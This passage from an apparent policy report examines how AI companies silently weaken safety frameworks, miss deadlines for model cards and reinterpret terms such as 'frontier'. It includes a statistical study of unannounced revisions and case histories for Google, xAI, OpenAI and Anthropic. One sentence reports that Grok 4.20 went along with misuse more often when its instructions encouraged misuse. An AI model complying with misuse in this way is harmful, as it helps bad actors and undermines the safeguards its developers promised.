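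A limit of one lie in two is lenient, and xAI had already avoided applying it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing a version of the framework that contained the limit. xAI reinterpreted the limit, arguing that it did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could still see the conflict and ask about it because the framework gave a number, whereas the current wording would give them nothing to compare the score with.

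The June revision also came after California's transparency law took effect. The law requires a public justification for material modifications but, as Zhu notes, does not define the term, so it is unclear whether xAI owed one.

### When a company says that its practice has not changed

Companies often answer complaints about deleted text by saying that they still do what the text described. Clark said this about the White House commitments, and OpenAI came close to saying it about its mission. It may well be true, since people rewrite web pages for routine reasons and a company can keep following a rule it no longer displays. Whether anyone can check this depends on what the rule required.

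| Text that changed | Evidence about practice | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Contracts and partnerships with armed forces | Largely, except for classified work |
| OpenAI's wish to share its plans and capabilities | Research papers and technical details of models | Yes |
| Anthropic's page on sharing risk information | Communications with governments and other companies | Only if one of the parties discloses them |
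| Anthropic's page on bias research | Published research | Yes |
| OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models | Internal test records | Only if OpenAI publishes the results |
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | MASK scores | Yes, while xAI publishes them |

Outsiders can sometimes see that conduct changed along with the wording. OpenAI's military work grew after it deleted its ban on military use. The company also became less open, withholding GPT-4's size and training details when it released the model in 2023. The edits did not necessarily cause these changes. OpenAI probably edited the text because it already intended to behave differently, as Felix's second email suggests for the military ban.

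A company can truthfully say on the day of an edit that nothing has changed, and then change its practice a year later. OpenAI deleted the ban eleven months before its partnership with Anduril. If the ban had still been in place, OpenAI would have had to break it, reinterpret it or remove it in public. Instead, it could announce the partnership without mentioning the old rule.

Outsiders have little evidence beyond a company's word that it is keeping promises about private conduct, such as internal tests. They can still ask the company to restore a deleted sentence. If the practice is unchanged, the company gives up almost nothing by restoring the text, and Anthropic restored the White House commitments to its list. A company that refuses may have a legitimate reason, such as legal advice against making promises it isn't obliged to make, but refusing would still mean it wants to be free to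 stop.

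## How much of the change in safety frameworks goes unannounced

Somebody noticed each of the quiet edits described so far, so these cases can't show how often companies change a commitment without saying so. Zhu measured this for safety frameworks by comparing successive versions, commitment by commitment, and checking which changes a reader could have learned about from the company's own account. Readers could have fully identified a little over a third of the changes that way.

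### What Zhu counted

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. The collection has 43 files, including nine that companies replaced without changing the version label. It appears complete for Anthropic, which has revised its policy most often. *Published company policies*, an index from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the same nine versions of Anthropic's policy.

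Only seven of the twelve companies had published more than one version. They had made nineteen revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve. Of the seven revisions Zhu did not trace, five are ones for which Anthropic published a redline, and the other two are version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's. The figures therefore leave out Anthropic's decision in version 2.1 to drop its promise about ASL-4.

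Zhu compared the versions commitment by commitment, counting any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether worded as "must", "may" or something in between. For each commitment in an earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the next one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the later version for new commitments. The comparison produced 710 entries. Zhu used the six criteria given earlier, such as scope and strength of obligation, to judge whether each change was material.

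For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu coded one important change in Meta's April 2026 changelog as announced, because Meta wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. In its changelog, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence" without saying whether the discussions became more or less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. The next year, it replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable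 levels". Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account and coded it as silent.

### Calculating the silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways because a partly announced change could reasonably count as either announced or silent.

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
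- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made 42 material changes to its safety framework, of which 30 were weakenings, 2 were strengthenings and 10 were additions. OpenAI announced 18 of them, including the provision about competitors' safeguards. It partly announced 14 and did not mention 10, including the footnote on fine-tuned models. The strict rate of unannounced change, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 0.57 (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes OpenAI did not mention, is 0.24 (10 of 42).

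With only 42 changes, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.71 for the strict rate and from 0.13 to 0.39 for the lenient one. The data include only one OpenAI revision and do not cover the rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026.

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with some kind of account. Five accounts are itemised, meaning the company listed individual changes in a changelog. The other three are narrative, meaning the company described the revision in prose, usually in an announcement.

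| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
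| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

In the pooled data, 64% of material changes went unannounced by the strict standard (interval 59% to 69%) and 30% by the lenient standard (interval 26% to 35%). For about a third of all material changes, the company named the general area but not the specific change.

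These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that the 392 changes are independent, and one team may have written the account of 80 of them in a single week. If each of the eight revisions counts as one observation, the average strict rate is 66%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 76%. By this calculation too, companies leave most changes at least partly unannounced.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company loosens three neighbouring commitments and mentions none of them, that counts as three silent changes, although a reader might see one. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a whole section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The rates by commitment are more useful to someone who relies on a particular commitment, such as a customer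 who cares about outside testing, while the rates by section suit a reader who only wants to know which parts of the document to reread.

Zhu leaves xAI out of the pooled rates because the company published no account of any of its four revisions to compare the changes with. That is reasonable for measuring how complete accounts are, but under the definitions used here, a weakening that the company never mentions is a quiet edit whether or not it published a changelog. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

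Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it is impossible to say whether AI companies leave more of their changes unannounced than, say, banks do when revising their risk policies.

### How reliable the coding is

A system built on Anthropic's Claude did the initial coding of all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one.

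Zhu then had Claude repeat the whole exercise three times without access to the earlier codes. The runs mostly agreed with one another, but they used the "partly announced" label much more often than Zhu had. So Zhu reread all 249 entries on which any run had disagreed, asked fresh copies of the model to code those entries blind, and reviewed the remaining disagreements.

This work cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, although the companies' documents had not changed. Most of the drop came from entries Zhu first coded as silent and now accepted as partly announced. The lenient rate evidently depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts silent and partly announced entries alike as unannounced.

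The strict rate has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a distinction between announced and partly announced changes that is hard to apply consistently. Zhu gave a sample of fifty entries to two other Claude models and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its inventor, Klaus Krippendorff, set 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it, partly announced it or left it out. Nearly all of the disagreements on that second question were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

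Even so, the overall strict rates for the sample were similar, at 52% and 55% from the two models' codes and 58% from Zhu's.

Zhu was the only human coder, which Zhu considers the study's most serious limitation. Zhu also wrote the codebook, settled the disputes and knew the hypothesis, and a model that follows the codebook will reproduce any bias in it. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. If Claude models tend to read Anthropic's accounts too generously or too harshly, comparing the models with one another would not reveal it. Zhu has published the sample and instructions so that other people can code the sample themselves.

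### Weakenings and strengthenings

Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Zhu found that companies had weakened, removed or relocated the commitment in 230 of 306 cases (75%, with an interval of 70% to 80%). Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions, and their overall share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all material changes. But that would overstate how much companies strengthened their frameworks, since a new commitment can be trivial or can partly replace a stronger one that they removed. Meta's 2026 revision alone accounts for 57 of the additions. The safest reading is that companies usually loosened the promises they had already made while adding new ones.

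Stelling and colleagues saw the same kind of loosening in two revisions that appeared while they were scoring frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider, in deployment decisions, how much risk a model would add relative to competitors' models. These changes lowered the companies' scores on criteria such as outside verification and defining how much risk is acceptable.

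Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may have changed its framework because it learned that a commitment was badly designed, or may have simplified its public text while strengthening its internal practice. Outsiders cannot easily tell such cases from a real retreat without a changelog that gives reasons.

The tables by Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered a score, whereas Zhu also recorded strengthenings, ten in the xAI revision and seven in Google DeepMind's. xAI's February text was a draft, so loosening it was less serious than loosening a final policy. The two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu calibrated the codebook using some of the changes that Stelling and colleagues had found.

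Zhu also tested whether companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. The answer depends on which rate is used.

| Type of change | Number with an account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |

On the strict reading, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings is 18 percentage points. By a standard test, a gap this large has about a 2% probability of arising by chance. On the lenient reading, the gap is three points, which could easily be chance. Companies omitted weakenings from their accounts about as often as strengthenings, but they described 37% of weakenings vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

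In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had referred to progress accelerating to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers knew that the definitions had changed but would not have guessed that the number was gone. On the strict reading, the company announced none of the 17 weakenings in that revision and only three of the seven strengthenings.

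The gap remained after both rounds of recoding, and it runs the same way in seven of the eight revisions. If companies announced weakenings and strengthenings equally clearly, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Several revisions also had very few strengthenings to compare, and OpenAI's had only two. More importantly, the gap depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, where the coders agreed least. There is some evidence that companies describe weakenings less clearly than strengthenings, but Zhu's data do not show that they omit weakenings more often.

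### Changelogs, announcements and redlines

Zhu could not establish that itemised lists of changes were more complete than narrative accounts. The strict rate was 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones. Zhu recalculated the difference for each of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as narrative, and about one in eight gave a gap at least as large as the actual one. On the lenient reading, the rates were almost equal, at 29% for itemised accounts and 32% for narrative ones.

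Longer accounts were not reliably more complete either. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy and still left 58 of 86 material changes unannounced or only partly announced. Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 has only 358 words but the lowest strict rate of the eight. Much of Anthropic's account explains why the company loosened its commitments, which is useful to readers but does not identify which commitments changed.

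Zhu assigned a rate of zero to the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, because a redline shows every edit. Zhu checked this on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, whose redline marks five material changes. Anthropic's changelog and web page together fully identified three of them, partly identified a fourth and omitted the fifth.

The rate of zero is a little generous, because Anthropic never stated the direction of those two changes. By the standard Zhu applied to prose accounts, the strict rate would be two in five even with the redline. Zhu acknowledges that the zero is partly circular. Still, someone with the redline can find both passages and compare the old and new wording, whereas a reader of the changelog would not know that one of them had changed.

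These rates leave out the nine files that companies replaced without changing the version label. Only Meta's replacement altered any commitments. Meta narrowed the policy's scope and replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the rule about when it would withhold a model.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for the missing changes, both from the sociology of organisations. The first, structural secrecy, comes from Diane Vaughan's research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. A presidential commission had given the impression that NASA managers knowingly broke rules to launch on time. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes examining three of the most controversial supposed violations, finding that NASA staff had followed the rules, and concluding that the accident resulted from "mistake,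 not misconduct".

Part of Vaughan's explanation is structural secrecy, which arises because large organisations divide their work among specialists, so each group sees only its own part and nobody sees the whole. By this explanation, the people who write a safety framework's changelog list the changes they meant to make, but may not know that a sentence disappeared when somebody merged two sections. This would leave many gaps in a company's account, but it gives no reason to expect the gaps to favour the company.

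The second explanation is decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting the formal structures society expects. To protect that legitimacy, they keep the structures only loosely connected to one another and to their daily work. A firm might employ economists whose reports reassure investors even if nobody inside the firm reads them. Nils Brunsson later called a similar gap between talk and action "organised hypocrisy". Decoupling predicts that a company that publishes a safety framework partly for appearances will advertise the changes that strengthen it and say less about those that weaken it.

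Zhu concludes that the many partly announced changes fit structural secrecy, and that the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about their new projects.

The case for structural secrecy is stronger than the case for decoupling. Companies failed to fully announce 52% of strengthenings and 62% of additions, which a company concerned mainly with its image would have wanted people to know about. The only evidence for decoupling is the strict gap, which may have another cause. Zhu gives every material change equal weight, so replacing a single word counts as much as adding a new testing programme. If weakenings tend to be smaller edits than strengthenings, companies would describe them less clearly even without meaning to hide them.

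Coding the size of each change would help test this, but only internal records could show what a changelog's writers knew. Vaughan was able to reject the theory of misconduct because the Challenger investigation had placed more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in a public archive. Outsiders have no comparable records for AI companies' changelogs.

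## Missed deadlines and late model documentation

Zhu's method can't detect a missed deadline, because missing one doesn't change the text of the pledge. Outsiders can notice some missed deadlines more easily than others, depending on what the company promised.

Some pledges set a date, so anyone can check whether the company met it. Others promise a document to accompany an event, usually a model card for a new model. These are harder to judge, because the pledge seldom states how soon the document must appear, and the company may deny that the event has happened yet. A few pledges promise a quantity, such as an amount of computing power. Outsiders can rarely check these, since only the company knows how much it has supplied.

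### Dates that passed

xAI had two deadlines for its safety framework and missed both. At Seoul it had promised a framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In a draft with that date, xAI (2025) gave only placeholders for its thresholds, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology, and left the real numbers to "a future version". The draft also applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds, so this was not the promised framework. xAI did not pretend otherwise, since it printed "DRAFT" on every page, which makes this a missed deadline and not a reinterpretation.

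In the same draft, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", or by about 10 May. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that The Midas Project had noticed the missed deadline. A second copy from xAI (2025) contains the same sentence but is dated 20 February, which could put the deadline ten days later. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after 10 May and 191 days after the Paris summit opened. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little, partly because its main test for misalignment was the MASK honesty benchmark.

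In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and publishers tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train models on them. OpenAI said its goal was to have the tool in place by 2025, but it had not released it when the year began. A goal is a weaker commitment than a promise, but creators had few other ways to keep their work out of training data.

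Anthropic has described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, as an independent body that helps hold the company accountable. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents indicated that the Trust would appoint three of five directors, a majority, by November 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Two were the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the Trust could have chosen two at most. Anthropic had not answered Obsolete's question about this when the article was published. The company may not have been at fault, since the Trust may have had the power to appoint a majority but been slow to use it.

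The shortest delay was three days, and it is known only because Anthropic disclosed it in October 2024. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months, and it had finished its latest round late. Anthropic said the extra days had let its staff get better at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Its new policy extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

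Anthropic listed three other shortfalls in the same review. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. They had also replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. But that delay alone does less to justify the remedy, a rule that allows three more months between tests. Unlike in the other cases, Anthropic openly disclosed the lapse, so readers could judge the longer interval against the reason given.

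### Gemini 2.5 Pro, day by day

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model "experimental" and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google opened the model to all free users, writing on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap", as TIME later reported.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental, and that Google would publish one when the model went into production.

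The model card was still missing on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had also not answered their questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. The UK institute had tested earlier versions of Gemini.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and now called the model a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that the card was six pages long and had little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager" and pointed out that it gave no results from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous output. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had decided to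 withhold results until every user had the model. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a fuller report with the final version and said it would publish such reports "once per model family".

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned outside testers for the first time but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of the reports up to then identified the testers or stated whether any government had been involved.

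PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published an open letter on 29 August. In it, sixty British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered that the company was fulfilling them and that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute. The spokesperson also told TIME that the testers had included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had given the model to the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March, although a reader of the first statement would probably have assumed that the institute received it before release.

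### The charge against the Seoul text

Both TIME and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) place the Seoul summit in February 2024. It took place in May, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May. The commitments' full wording, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), supports some of the lawmakers' charges better than others.

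One of the best practices the companies affirmed is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. The text gives no date, so Google complied on 16 April on a literal reading, but that reading would make the promise require almost nothing. People need the information when they decide whether to use a model, and by 2024 leading developers often published a model card on launch day. An informed reader could reasonably have expected one at about the time of release.

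**Clause I** covers assessing risks before deployment. Google said it had done this, and nothing it later published contradicts that, although unfinished testing would also produce a late and thin model card. Under the clause, companies "should" also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from their home governments. The commitments define a home government by where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Giving the British institute late access therefore broke no explicit rule. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of this clause.

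Clause VII, on transparency, also has no deadline. It requires companies to be open about how they carry out the other clauses, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Google might have defended its short model card on those grounds, but did not in the replies that Fortune and TIME published.

The case against Google is strongest on Clause VIII, which covers outside involvement. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help assess the risks of their models. The words "if at all" mean that a company with no outside testers has to say so. Google's first card did not mention outside testing, its second gave no details, and the company did not explain the UK institute's role until 157 days after the release. Google could argue that a general account of its testing process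 would satisfy the clause, without naming the testers for each model. But it would still have to explain governments' role, which it declined to do when reporters asked.

Google had also signed the 2023 White House agreement, which is more specific about what reports should contain. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google agreed to publish a report on each major public release that surpassed the existing state of the art, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. This agreement has no deadline either, but the model card of 16 April did not contain what Google had promised.

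The delay is therefore a missed deadline only if the deadline is the date by which an informed reader would have expected the card. Google's answers on 2 and 3 April also point to different kinds of failure. Google accepted that it owed a card when it called the card "forthcoming", but calling the release "experimental" implied that the card was not yet due, which is closer to a reinterpretation.

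### What counts as a release

Doshi's argument has some merit. A company may want to show an unfinished model to a limited group and revise it based on their comments before the full launch, so a card for the early version could soon be out of date. But Google had already offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people, and the supposed test version was its most capable model.

A rule that ties the card to a production launch is also weak because some models never reach production. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". If Google applied Doshi's rule strictly, it could offer a model like that to the public and withdraw it without ever having to publish a report.

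The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, said Google's approach was like selling a car and asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

If a report were required on the same day, staff might rush the tests or write them up badly, a concern much like the one Anthropic raised about its three-month interval. A company could avoid this by promising to run the tests before public access and publish the full report within, say, thirty days afterward. That would demand less than the lawmakers wanted, but outsiders could check the date without settling what "experimental" means.

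OpenAI had a similar problem a month before Google. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and published the system card 22 days later. At first only subscribers to its most expensive plan could use the tool, and OpenAI issued the card when it extended access to its other paying customers. If a limited release doesn't count, the card was arguably on time. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release, so only the documentation may have been late.

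### xAI's late cards, and other cases in 2026

Elon Musk presented Grok 4 in a live demonstration on 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4*, 2025). Eight days later, xAI had still not published a system card (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, as is the finished safety framework. If xAI published the card that day, it was 42 days late. But TIME wrote on 29 August that no safety report for Grok 4 existed yet, so either TIME had missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. AI Lab Watch confirms that the card and the framework came out together, and describes the card as xAI's first.

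xAI had promised less than Google about documentation. It was not one of the seven companies in the first White House agreement, and in its draft framework it said only that it "may publish" items such as benchmark results. Its main public commitment to report on its models was therefore the undated one from Seoul.

The delays continued in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, states that the model was already available in the company's consumer apps. The card doesn't give a release date, so the length of the delay is unclear. Users might have wanted some of its results earlier. In one automated audit, for example, Grok 4.20 went along with misuse more often than its predecessors when its instructions encouraged misuse.

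xAI, by then doing business as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The next day, the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* reported that there was no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. The delay was much shorter than for Grok 4, but by then California law required timely documentation.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson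 later said that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used that model for seven days while Google referred them to evaluations of the previous one. The timing and the jump in the score make this likely but don't prove it, since a company can also raise a score by letting the same model reason for longer.

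The same article criticises OpenAI over safeguards for a coding model, not over a late report. Meta's best-known documentation problem, from April 2025, concerned content rather than lateness. Its card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta has since risen from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index covers many safety practices, so these rankings are weak evidence of whether either company publishes on time.

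### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over the next four years. The pledge was unusually concrete and helped attract researchers who needed computing power for their experiments.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing people familiar with the team's work, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. OpenAI has published no figures that confirm or refute their account.

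The pledge isn't due until July 2027. It covers a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which is a small part of what it has now, so the company could still deliver the full amount without giving up much of its current capacity. But OpenAI never published the total, a schedule or a running count, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is behind. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company, which is even harder to check because a company can describe a lot of ordinary product work as safety work.

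### How late each item was

For model documentation, the table below treats the day of public release as the due date, which is the strictest reading of these pledges.

| Promise | Due | Delivered | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability tests every three months | Before October 2024 | Three days after the interval ended | 3 |
| Anthropic: Trust appoints three of five directors | November 2024 | Not by 22 May 2025 | At least 173 |
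| OpenAI: Media Manager | Start of 2025 | Not by then | Unknown |
| OpenAI: deep research system card | February 2025 | Same month | 22 |
| xAI: safety framework promised at Seoul | 10 February 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 191 |
| xAI: updated framework promised in its draft | About 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | About 102 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; detailed results on 28 April | 22; 34 |
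| xAI: Grok 4 model card | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Google: card for the model that probably ran Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 system card | Before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| SpaceXAI: Grok 4.5 model card | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| OpenAI: 20% of 2023 computing power | July 2027 | No public figures | Not yet due |

As with the quiet edits, these are only the cases that somebody noticed. The missed deadlines were very different failures. Google and OpenAI published their missing cards within weeks, while xAI went half a year without the thresholds it had promised to governments.

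### California's deadline for model documentation

California's transparency act, SB 53, sets a deadline that the voluntary pledges lack. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card containing the required information is enough.

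The Act also defines deployment, though not quite as the British lawmakers wanted. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could still argue that an "experimental" release falls under this exception, but the argument would be weak for a model that anyone could use for free.

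Grok 4.5 is an early test of the rule. xAI (2025) stated in its December 2025 framework that it complied with the Act. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reported that The Midas Project argued the company may have broken the law by launching Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. The model card is dated six days after the launch, which supports that argument unless SpaceXAI had published the required information elsewhere.

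Critics say European rules on publication are looser. In Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, a policy specialist at the think tank Pour Demain objected that companies don't have to publish their model reports until after deployment. In California, a large developer that publishes a report late can face the same fines as one that breaches its safety framework, but only if the state's attorney general sues.

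## Reinterpretation of the terms a pledge depends on

Disputes over what a pledge means are harder to settle than missed deadlines, where outsiders can at least point to a date. Without editing the pledge, a company can argue that it never covered the case at hand, because a word such as "frontier" means something narrower than people had assumed.

Some changes in meaning are harmless. Companies wrote many of these terms before they had a model to apply them to, and readers benefit when a company explains what it meant. Three tests help distinguish an honest clarification from a reinterpretation.

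1. The reader test: what would an informed reader have understood by the term when the company first used it?
2. The timing test: did the company give the new meaning well before the term was about to bind it, or only at that point or later?
3. The direction test: does the new meaning widen or narrow what the company may do?

The reader test determines whether the meaning changed, and the other two show how much the company gained from the change. They don't reveal motive, since a company may not discover that a term is badly drafted until it first has to use it.

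Companies sometimes write a term's new meaning into the policy and announce the change. Under this report's definitions, this is an announced revision, as are several of the cases below. The tests are still useful for these cases, because a published definition can excuse the same conduct that a spokesperson's remark can.

### Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. That same week, OpenAI promised to publish its safety findings with each "frontier model release", so the promise applied to a model only if it counted as "frontier".

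OpenAI's reading was defensible, because people in the field usually reserve the term "frontier model" for the most capable models, and OpenAI already sold reasoning models, such as o1, that were better at hard problems. But OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, even though it said in the first version of that card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either. Anyone who followed the company could reasonably have expected a card for GPT-4.1. That expectation came from OpenAI's habits rather than a promise, as with the invented company that published cards for three years without ever committing to do so.

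The other two tests count against OpenAI. It explained its reading only after releasing the model without a card, and that reading excused it from publishing one. But this is a weak case of reinterpretation, because the first reader might well have agreed with OpenAI.

The term "frontier" is a bigger problem than this one model because it is relative. A company could release a model more capable than anything that existed a year earlier without having to report on it, as long as the company already sold a better one.

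### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

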